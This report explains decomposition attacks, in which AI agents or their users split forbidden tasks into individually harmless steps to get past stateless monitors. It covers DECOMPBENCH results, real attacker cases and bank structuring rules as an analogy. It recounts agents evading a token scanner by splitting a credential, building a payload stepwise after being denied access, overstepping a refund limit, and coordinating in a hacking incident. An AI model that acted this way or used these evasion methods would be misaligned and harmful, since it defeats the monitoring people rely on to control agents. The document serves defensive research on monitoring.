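# Splitting harmful actions into many individually permitted steps, and how monitors can detect it

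## Why checking one step at a time misses a split action

Splitting means reaching a forbidden outcome through steps that are each permitted on their own. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. People were doing it long before AI, for example by dividing cash deposits to stay under the amount that a bank must report. It has become a problem for AI because software built on language models now carries out long tasks for people, and the usual safeguard checks those tasks one step at a time.

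### Agents, tools and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each turn, the model reads the record so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something, such as search the web, write a file or make a payment. The tool's output goes into the record, and the loop repeats. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and what it may use them on. A company might let an agent read every customer's file but send email only to colleagues.

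A step is one action or request that a monitor can judge, such as a tool call, a payment or a question to a model. A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's steps and their results in one run. A monitor allows, blocks or flags steps, and it can be a rule, a classifier or a second language model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by the part of the trajectory it reads, how often it scores suspicion, and how it computes that score. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more harm but interrupts more harmless work. A spending limit fits the same description, with the amount as the score and the limit as the threshold.

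Checking each step separately is now routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's programming agent would, on most subscription plans, send tool calls through a classifier instead of asking the user to approve them. Users had been approving requests out of habit, accepting 97% of them. Single-step checks are useful when one step is dangerous by itself. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

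A monitor that checks one step at a time needs a definition of a step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program's contents. These choices rule out the simplest kind of splitting, which happens within a single command or file.

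A stateless check judges the current step alone. A stateful check also uses stored information about earlier steps. For example, a limit on each payment is stateless, while a limit on total monthly payments is stateful. Claude Code's classifier is partly stateful because it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. However, it uses them mainly to decide whether the user authorised the current action. Stateless checks remain attractive because, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out, they are easy to install, test and run at scale.

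### The problem stated formally

Suppose a trajectory consists of steps a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Let s(aᵢ) be the score that a stateless monitor gives step i, and θ its threshold. Let V equal 1 if the whole sequence produces a forbidden outcome and 0 if it does not. The monitor misses a split action when

s(aᵢ) < θ for every i, and V(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = 1.

Both conditions can hold because permitted steps can combine into an action that is not permitted. In mathematical terms, permitted steps are not closed under combination, just as numbers below 500 are not closed under addition. For example, 300 and 400 are both below 500, but their sum is 700.

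Stewart makes the same point about fairness rules in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, using a three-stage hiring process. A standard requires a protected group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the majority's. Each stage meets it exactly, but the ratio over the whole process is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the process fails. This can happen without anyone planning it, and an auditor can't detect the violation from the three verdicts alone because all three are passes.

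Single-step checks are enough in some settings, such as Stewart's example of a spam filter that classifies each email independently. One condition Stewart proposes for this is that adding a compliant step to a compliant trajectory never produces a violation. Stewart offers these conditions as rules of thumb, without proof.

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that a safety review that passes each agent separately guarantees nothing about what the agents can do together. The proof uses a small example in which a forbidden capability f becomes available only to someone who holds two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂. An agent with only u₁ cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is familiar from logic and computer security. A count of how common such joint requirements are is more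 informative. They appeared in 42.6% of recorded multi-tool trajectories from public benchmarks, which measures how often ordinary work has this structure, not how often it leads to harm.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a broader result. No algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can decide this, but the computation is intractable in the worst case. This rules out a perfect monitor but leaves open how much an imperfect one can catch on the tasks people actually give agents.

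A better classifier for single steps cannot solve this problem, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, because honest users also want many parts of a split task. A matched benign request is a harmless user's request for the same thing that a split attack also asks for. If the two requests are identical, a stateless monitor receives the same input and can only block both or allow both. Such overlap is easy to find. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 harmless requests for 365 pieces of functionality that their 91 forbidden tasks required.

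A monitor that checks one request at a time is unlikely to catch a split task by chance. The harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues took from an earlier dataset have a median of seven requests each. Suppose all seven look ordinary, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. An honest user who makes seven ordinary requests has the same chance of being flagged.

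### Additive and compositional splitting

Additive splitting divides one quantity into amounts within a limit. Suppose an office agent may spend up to $500 per purchase without approval, and someone wants $1,200 of furniture. Three purchases of $400 all pass because the check doesn't track the running total. If the limit were lowered to $300, four purchases of $300 would still pass, and many more ordinary purchases would need a manager's approval.

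Even adding up the steps does not always show whether someone split an action deliberately. The US Army's purchase-card rule, *Split Purchases*, prohibits cardholders from breaking up a *known* requirement to stay within a limit. In the rule's example of a permitted case, a cardholder orders $6,000 of goods for a customer on Monday, then orders another $5,000 from the same vendor when the same customer makes a second request on Wednesday. This is allowed because the cardholder did not know on Monday that the second request was coming. Someone who knew about the full $11,000 from the start could leave exactly the same payment record.

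Compositional splitting divides a task into parts that are harmful only in combination. For example, an employer might publish an anonymous staff survey showing each person's answers, office and year of joining, and a staff directory listing names, offices and joining years. An agent is allowed to send either document to an outside researcher. But if only one person in the Lisbon office joined in 2019, a reader with both documents can identify that person's answers.

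A monitor can't catch this by adding up a quantity. It would have to store which reports the researcher already has and recognise that this particular pair is a problem. Recognising the pair is much harder, since nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) made an early version of this argument about chatbots. It said that censoring particular answers does not stop a person from reconstructing what the censor meant to withhold, because pieces of knowledge build on one another. The paper also accepts that proper defences will have some downside for harmless users.

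Only some harmful tasks can be split this way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) requires that a valid test case be a harmful task with several dependent steps, each of which looks harmless alone. The task must also be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split it.

### Users who split tasks, and agents that do it themselves

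The person giving the instructions may do the splitting. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believes a state sponsored them. The attackers divided the operation into small tasks that seemed innocent, kept the wider purpose from the model, and presented the work as defensive testing.

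An agent can also carry out part of a forbidden action without anyone asking for a partial version. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an operator requested a $1,200 refund from a support agent whose limit was $500 per call. The agent should have passed the request to someone with more authority. In six trials it instead issued a $500 refund that the customer had not agreed to accept. It did not pay the remainder in further instalments in any trial, so this was not full splitting, but the per-call limit still let through part of a payment that needed approval.

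The evidence available to a monitor depends on whether the user or the agent splits the task. A user can keep the plan on paper or on another computer, so the service receives only fragments. When an agent divides its own work, the original instruction and the later steps usually pass through the operator's systems, so a complete record may exist. But that record may contain no hostile intent. Anthropic tuned its Claude Code classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, where the agent exceeds what the user authorised while trying to help.

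### Where the steps can be

Whatever a stateful check adds up over is its accumulation unit. It might be a session, an account, a group of accounts or all traffic. The right choice depends on where the steps of a campaign are, a campaign being all the steps that serve one forbidden outcome. They can lie apart in several ways:

- Over time. Harmless work can fill the gaps between the relevant steps, so a check that stores only the last few may lose the earlier ones. The unit has to cover a long enough period.
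- Across sessions. Many safeguards start afresh with each conversation, and *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that they therefore cannot detect a threat that builds up over several. An account's whole history would cover these steps.
- Across accounts. One person can open several, and the unit must then be a group of accounts that the service has reason to link. Monitors that score one agent's record at a time cannot detect misuse that shows only across many, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, observe.
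- Across agents. A main agent often delegates to subagents, and a subagent receives its narrow instruction as if a user had given it. Claude Code therefore checks the work both when the main agent hands it over and when the results return. Agents can also coordinate without direction from a user, as OpenAI's did on an unsanctioned message board in the hacking incident that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines.
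- Across service providers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, model an attacker who asks a strong, guarded model for the difficult parts and combines the answers with a weaker model on a private machine. No single company holds a record of the whole campaign.

If a monitor groups requests too narrowly, it splits a campaign into separate histories that each look harmless. Grouping too widely combines the requests of unrelated people, and the monitor may flag a plot that none of them is part of. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers reach the same person or group. The harm depends on the second set, but the service observes the first.

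Even checking a complete run can miss a split action. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) describes pairs of runs that each follow the rules but together break them. Nine language models approved almost all of the individual actions, but they flagged the problem when they could read both runs.

### Recall, false positives and rare harm

Recall is the share of harmful campaigns or steps that a monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags or blocks. The chance that a particular alert is real depends on both numbers and on how common harm is.

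Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

- Real alerts: 80% of 100, which is 80.
- False alerts: 1% of 999,900, which is 9,999.
- Share of alerts that are real: 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%.

An investigator would review about 126 alerts for each real one. For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless session in 12,500. Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it for computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that there was still no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%, which is reasonable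 for comparing monitors, but at 10% the service above would produce about 100,000 false alerts.

False positives add up over a session, even when the rate per action is low. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% per action for its full Claude Code classifier, which also missed 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Claude Code can tolerate this because a blocked agent usually needs only one retry, and it stops for a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A service that closed the customer's account at the first alert would need a far lower false positive rate.

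## How often split tasks get past current AI safeguards

The most direct figures come from DECOMPBENCH, a test set by Kothamasu and colleagues that compares how AI agents respond to a harmful task given whole and the same task given in pieces. Research on the problem dates from 2024, when *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt) and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov and colleagues) showed that splitting works against language models. DECOMPBENCH tests splitting on agents that can change files and databases. Reports of real attacks are less exact, but they show how people use splitting in practice.

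### How DECOMPBENCH works

Agents work in a simulated company with real software and invented data. The software includes a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. The 253 tasks cover eight kinds of harm, such as data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. A task involves 2.6 of these services on average.

An earlier test set, MT-AgentRisk, took harmful requests from other collections and spread them over several turns. Requests that weren't designed for splitting may not divide cleanly, so a piece can still look harmful or be something no attacker would ask for. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be divisible from the start. They wrote 101 outlines by hand, each a graph of abstract steps with arrows showing which steps need the output of earlier ones. A program then assigned each step one of 335 ordinary operations, such as querying a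 database or posting a message. A language model wrote the final goal as an instruction, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

A valid task had to be harmful as a whole, consist of dependent steps that look harmless alone, and be too hard for a weak model without safeguards. The graph ensures that the steps depend on one another, but making each one look harmless takes extra work. Neutral operations become suspicious once a task names real targets, as when adding a row to a table becomes adding a backdated row to an audit log. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each task as a series of subtasks that separate an operation from the details that make it harmful. This produced 1,522 subtasks, or about six per task.

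To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers gave them to three guard models (classifiers that screen text for harmful content). Each model judged each subtask without seeing the others and labelled about 97% of them harmless. A human reviewer checked 150 subtasks and agreed with the guard models' labels 95% to 99% of the time.

If flags were independent, a guard model that flags 3% of subtasks would flag at least one part of about 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶). The guard models checked only the wording of each instruction. Some of the details that pointed to harm were in files that the instructions referred to, so a monitor that opened those files would have had more evidence.

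### Results for whole and split tasks

Seven agents attempted every task in both forms. In the split form, they received the subtasks in order, and the researchers cleared the conversation history after each one. This imitates an attacker who uses a different account for each subtask. Files and database entries stayed in place, so later subtasks could build on earlier results.

A task counted as completed only if it passed every check on the outcome, such as whether a particular row was now in the database. About three quarters of the checks used only fixed rules, and a language model helped judge the rest. A task counted as refused if the agent declined the whole task or any of its subtasks. The table gives the results as percentages of the 253 tasks.

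| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

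Six agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of split ones. Splitting raised the success rate of attacks on them from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks, so splitting had less room to reduce its refusals, but the attack success rate still doubled.

Refusal rates are a better measure than success rates of how often splitting gets past a safeguard, because success also depends on the agent's skill. The agents refused at most one split task in six. The researchers ran the four larger agents only once. With 253 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, which is small compared with the differences between whole and split tasks.

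### Why the remaining split tasks failed

Most incomplete split tasks failed because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused 16.6% of all split tasks and made mistakes on another 35.2%, leaving 51.8% incomplete. Across the seven agents, mistakes account for 67.9% to 97.2% of incomplete split tasks. Mistakes outnumber refusals because each instruction is designed to look like routine work, which gives the agent little reason to refuse, but the work is still technically demanding.

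For four of the seven agents, the most common mistake was misusing a service, for example by sending a malformed command. In other cases the agent couldn't find the right table or forged unconvincing records. Splitting also causes some errors. An agent with no memory of the conversation has to rely on saved files, and if it misreads one value, the error carries into every later subtask. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures, the first error came in the last third of the subtasks.

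These mistakes offer little protection. The agents passed 61.9% to 87.4% of the individual checks on split tasks, so an incomplete attack could still do much of the intended damage.

The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. Refusals also contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 11 percentage points more split tasks than GPT-5-mini and completed 20 points fewer, so refusals could explain about half of that gap. They could explain about a third of the gap between the two Claude models.

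To confirm that the whole tasks were too hard for a weak model, the researchers also gave them to a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which its publisher had modified so that it no longer refuses. It attempted every task but completed none, passing only 5.9% of the checks. An attacker with only this model would therefore need help from a stronger one. Since the stronger models refuse most whole tasks, the attacker has a reason to split them.

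The control is narrow because the Llama model never attempted the split versions and is far weaker than the best models people can run without safeguards. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7% of the tasks without splitting. As freely available models improve, more attackers will be able to skip splitting.

### Limits of the test

DECOMPBENCH measures how agents respond to one automatic method of splitting. GPT-4o planned all the subtasks in advance and did not reword them when an agent refused. No task with even one refused subtask fully succeeded. A person who could rephrase the request or try another agent might succeed more often.

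The effect of splitting also depends on the tasks. The researchers ran three of their agents, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, on MT-AgentRisk for comparison. The agents refused 20.3% to 54.5% of whole tasks and 7.4% to 24.4% of split ones, and splitting raised their success rates from about 30% to between 44.7% and 50.7%. Splitting raised success rates in both test sets, but by less in MT-AgentRisk, where the agents refused fewer of the whole tasks.

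All the tasks are in English, and audit tampering and financial crime make up almost half of them. The invented data also leaves out much of what an attacker would face in a real company, such as colleagues who notice something odd. Simulated colleagues appear in 11% of the tasks, but only to supply information the agent needs.

The largest gap in DECOMPBENCH is that it tested no monitors with memory. Each agent judged every subtask alone, with the history cleared, so the results apply only to stateless checks. The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, test monitors that remember a user's earlier requests. DECOMPBENCH also contains no harmless tasks, so it cannot measure how many honest users a stricter agent would turn away.

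### Splitting in real attacks

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers' software split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software tracked the whole attack and combined the results from many sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, at several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages.

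Besides splitting the task, the attackers pretended to be doing defensive testing, which Anthropic describes as the key to winning Claude's cooperation. Because they used both methods together, the case can't show how far splitting alone would have taken them.

Someone with the full record could have seen much more than any single task revealed. Claude kept its working context across sessions over several days, and it recorded in files the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of the attack. The sustained activity, which a check on one step cannot measure, eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It has since started work on earlier detection and on ways to investigate distributed operations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment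 with many cooperating agents.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of a wider range of attackers. It drew on prompt logs from computers where they had used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Some attackers spread risky work over several sessions and files, which Talos judged an effective way past the models' safeguards. Talos presents splitting as one of several simple methods, although news coverage emphasised it, as in Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*. One of the most common methods was claiming to own the system under attack. Another was describing the work as part of a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws.

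The clearest example of splitting in the Talos analysis is Hephaestus, an attack toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures. No agent had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. The toolkit's instructions also described hostile actions in neutral words, so it is unclear how much of the success came from splitting.

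In another case, a person with little programming knowledge asked a model for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. Later requests revealed that the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already written the basic tool. A monitor that tracks earlier steps has to raise the alarm before the last essential piece is in place, but the evidence of bad intent may not appear until afterwards.

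More context can also mislead a model. One operator wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first called the plan close to phishing (fraud by deceptive messages). It dropped the objection when the operator said the recipients were former users of the operator's website, although the names of the data files pointed to other companies. A monitor that reads the whole conversation will also see the cover story, so it needs some way to check it.

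Talos also found people whose work looked legitimate. One researcher's agent searched a company's systems for weaknesses under the written rules of a bug bounty programme, tested what it found and prepared more than 40 reports. Many of these steps would also appear in an attack, so a monitor that flagged such sequences would have flagged this researcher too, unless it could confirm the company's permission.

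Talos did not count how often each method worked, so the logs can't be used to calculate a success rate for splitting. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the material online by accident, so the sample probably leaves out more careful attackers. Some attackers in the sample did not need to split tasks. When one model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which complied.

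### Agents that split work on their own initiative

People planned the splitting in all these attacks, but in at least one documented case an agent split something on its own initiative to get past a check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. While trying to solve a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password.

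The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the complete string never appeared in one place. It wrote in both its comments to the user and its private reasoning that the purpose was to get around the scanner. OpenAI does not say whether the attempt succeeded.

The model almost certainly meant to evade detection, but it split only one string, to get past a scanner that looked for a recognisable pattern. It did not spread a long task over many steps or sessions to mislead a monitor that was following its history.

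IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a second case. After a system denied it access, one of OpenAI's internal coding agents built a payload (the part of a program that carries out the intended action) in smaller steps. OpenAI's monitor reviewed such sessions after they ended, reading both the agents' actions and their reasoning, and sent suspicious ones to people. Tarre (2026), in a version of the same article for SecurityBrief New Zealand, reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so the total is weak evidence of how often agents split work unprompted.

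In the Hugging Face hacking incident of July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents divided the attack among themselves. This may not be an example of splitting a task to get past safeguards, because agents can share work simply to finish it faster, and METR did not report that these agents did so to escape a monitor. The agents also cut files into more than a million fragments to post on their message board, because the board limited the length of each entry.

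METR did find that the agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks. In one example, a scanner rejected files that contained a database token, and an agent planned to disguise part of the token. This resembles the case OpenAI described, except that the agent planned to disguise the token rather than divide it. The attempts METR saw were short-sighted workarounds for whatever blocked the agent's next move, and agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. METR relied on AI models to search the very long records and cannot rule out that they missed stronger examples.

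In several of these cases, the agents wrote down what they were trying to do, which gives a monitor direct evidence of intent. After its own incidents, OpenAI paused access to the long-running model and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

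The replay is encouraging, but it is a limited test because OpenAI used situations it already knew about and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI did not publish the monitor's recall or false positive rate. It describes the monitor's first version as deliberately conservative, and has since been adjusting it to interrupt harmless work less often.

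## How banks catch split deposits and very small thefts

US banks have dealt with additive splitting for about half a century. They must report large cash transactions to the government, and some customers split their cash into smaller transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. Government auditors have published detailed figures on what the resulting monitoring costs and how often it goes wrong. Such figures are still scarce for AI monitors that keep track of earlier steps.

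### The cash report and the daily total

*Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to report every deposit, withdrawal or other transfer of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank files a currency transaction report, or cash report, which identifies the person who carried out the transaction and the person it was for. The transaction still goes ahead, and most cash reports describe lawful business.

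A limit on each transaction is a stateless check, so a customer with $18,000 could avoid it by making two deposits of $9,000. The Treasury set the limit in 1972 and added a rule against this kind of splitting in 1987, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The current version of the rule, *Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day across all its domestic branches. Deposits and withdrawals count separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day has not reached the limit.

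Suppose a bank knows that all the deposits below are for the same customer.

| When | Deposits | Total for the business day | Cash report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $6,000 at one branch, $5,500 at another | $11,500 | Yes |
| Tuesday | $9,500 | $9,500 | No |
| Wednesday | $9,500 | $9,500 | No |
| Friday night and Saturday | $6,000, then $5,000 | $11,000, counted on the next Monday | Yes |

The duty to report depends on what the bank knows. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, once answered a question about a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN said that a financial institution must report when it knows of transactions that together pass the limit. A company that never combines its agents'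 records may not know about such transactions.

Even a perfect daily total leaves a large gap, because it goes back to zero every day. The most cash that can pass without a single cash report is

U = L × D × P × B,

where L is the limit, D is the number of business days, P is the number of people whom the banks cannot connect with one another, and B is the number of banks. One person using one bank for a year of 250 business days could deposit $2.5 million. With two helpers and a second bank, the figure would be $15 million. Lowering L reduces it, but also adds reports on honest customers. The other ways to reduce it are to add over longer periods, identify people better and combine the records of several banks.

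### Structuring as a separate offence

Congress dealt with the gap by making the splitting itself a crime. Before 1986, several federal appeals courts had held that dividing cash to avoid a report was not illegal. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now bans splitting transactions to evade a report, or helping someone else do so. The maximum prison term is five years, or ten if the person breaks another federal law at the same time or takes part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

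FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four other financial regulators, explains that structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The total need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The crime therefore depends on the customer's purpose, which doesn't appear in the bank's records. The Army's purchase-card rule has the same difficulty.

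The U.S. Supreme Court clarified what the offender must know in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues against its own funds. The casino supplied a limousine and an employee to escort him, and he bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. Each bank handled only one purchase, so no bank's daily total could have revealed the pattern.

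Ratzlaf admitted trying to avoid the reports but argued that the government also had to prove he knew this was illegal. The government replied that ordinary people do not structure cash innocently, so intending to avoid a report was wrongful enough. The Court sided with Ratzlaf, 5–4. The penalty clause at the time applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that "willfully" required more than an intent to avoid the reports.

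The majority also gave examples of structuring that hides no other crime. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might split deposits because they fear a report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* recounts that the decision forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases because investigators had not gathered evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Within the year, Congress removed the word "willfully" for this offence, effective 23 September 1994. Prosecutors must now prove that a person structured cash, knew that banks have to report amounts above $10,000, and intended to evade the report. They need not prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from crime.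 *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how investigators then applied the law to money from legal sources.

### How a bank detects structuring

A bank must file a suspicious activity report if transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a cash report. It does not have to prove intent. To detect such transactions, the bank identifies the people involved, adds up their transactions, looks for patterns over longer periods, and then decides whether to file.

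#### Identifying the person behind each deposit

People often deposit money that belongs to someone else, as when an employee deposits a restaurant's takings. The bank therefore has to record both the depositor and the owner before it can calculate either one's total.

GAO found that banks differ in when they start recording who made a cash transaction. Some record this for every transaction, some start at a low amount such as $500, and three large banks did so only above $10,000. Those three can still total the deposits into each account, but they may not notice one courier making small deposits into many accounts. A bank that records everyone can notice this, but it also collects a great deal of personal information that never leads to a report.

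The law requires anyone buying $3,000 or more of cashier's cheques, money orders or similar products with cash either to have an account that the bank verifies or to show identification. Banks therefore hold names for many purchases well below the reporting limit and can use them to connect purchases later.

#### Adding across branches and helpers

The bank then totals the cash by the person who carried it and by the person it was for. If three employees each deposit $4,000 for the same company, the company's total is $12,000 and the bank must file a report, although no employee has passed the limit. A courier who deposits $4,000 for each of three companies also reaches $12,000. Cash machine transactions and some armoured-car deliveries count toward these totals too. The examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, makes the bank's management responsible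 for ensuring that its systems add up transactions throughout the bank. (FFIEC is the council of US bank regulators, and BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the basis for all these rules.)

Software vendors told GAO that automated systems catch split deposits better than tellers do. The vendors have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a teller at one branch can hardly know about a deposit made at another an hour earlier.

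Adding up cash transactions by courier can also group unrelated people together. One large bank described cash reports naming more than 750 parties, which it divided by region. Officials at two federal agencies said that large combined reports may contain unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to follow. Investigators opened 52.4% of reports with more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of those with five or fewer. A report with more names matches more searches, so the difference does not show that larger reports were more useful.

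#### Looking for patterns over longer periods

A ruling in *Administrative Rulings* (1988) describes a customer who used cash to buy between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's cheques at a bank every day. The daily total never passed $10,000, so the bank never had to file a cash report. Over a five-day week, the purchases would have totalled between $45,000 and $49,500.

Banks must also look for this. In *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), FinCEN told a bank that deposits on different days do not count towards one cash report but can still be structuring, and that its monitoring should be able to detect them. A daily log is not enough to detect such deposits. CLA's training slides for banks (2018) quote a FinCEN penalty against The Foster Bank, whose log of large cash transactions did not let managers assess a customer's activity over several days.

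A bank can total cash deposits over a moving window of days, but a weekly limit would flag every busy restaurant. The distribution of the amounts is more informative. A shop that deposits its daily takings might bring in $6,200, $11,400 and $8,900 on three consecutive days. Someone avoiding reports never deposits more than $10,000, and many of their deposits are just below that amount. But a shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises might produce the same pattern by going to the bank each time it approaches that limit. FinCEN has therefore not set one pattern for all banks to search for, and expects each bank's monitoring to suit its customers, products and locations.

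#### Deciding whether to file

The FFIEC manual describes how staff manage the software's alerts, decide which ones justify a suspicious activity report, file the report, and watch for continuing activity. Staff can use evidence other than the transaction amounts. In the 1988 ruling, the teller also noticed that the customer tried to use a different teller for each purchase.

This step works only if there are enough people to do it. CLA's slides also quote FinCEN's 2012 penalty against HSBC Bank USA, which relied heavily on manual reviews even though its department for investigating alerts was severely understaffed.

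A bank generally must file a report within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. The report goes into a FinCEN database that holds reports from all institutions, so an investigator can search for one name across many banks. Investigators can then connect purchases like Ratzlaf's, as long as at least some of the banks found them suspicious or had another reason to file.

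### What the reports cost and how investigators use them

Financial institutions filed 167.5 million cash reports in the ten fiscal years from 2014 to 2023. The annual number rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably explains part of the increase, since $10,000 in 1972 had the buying power of about $72,880 in 2023.

GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of these reports through FinCEN's search portal by the end of the ten years. In 2023, counting the agencies' internal systems as well, they opened fewer than 3% of the ten-year collection. These figures are only a rough measure of how much investigators use the reports, because an investigator can download up to 5,000 at once without reading them, or read a report's main details on a search page without opening it.

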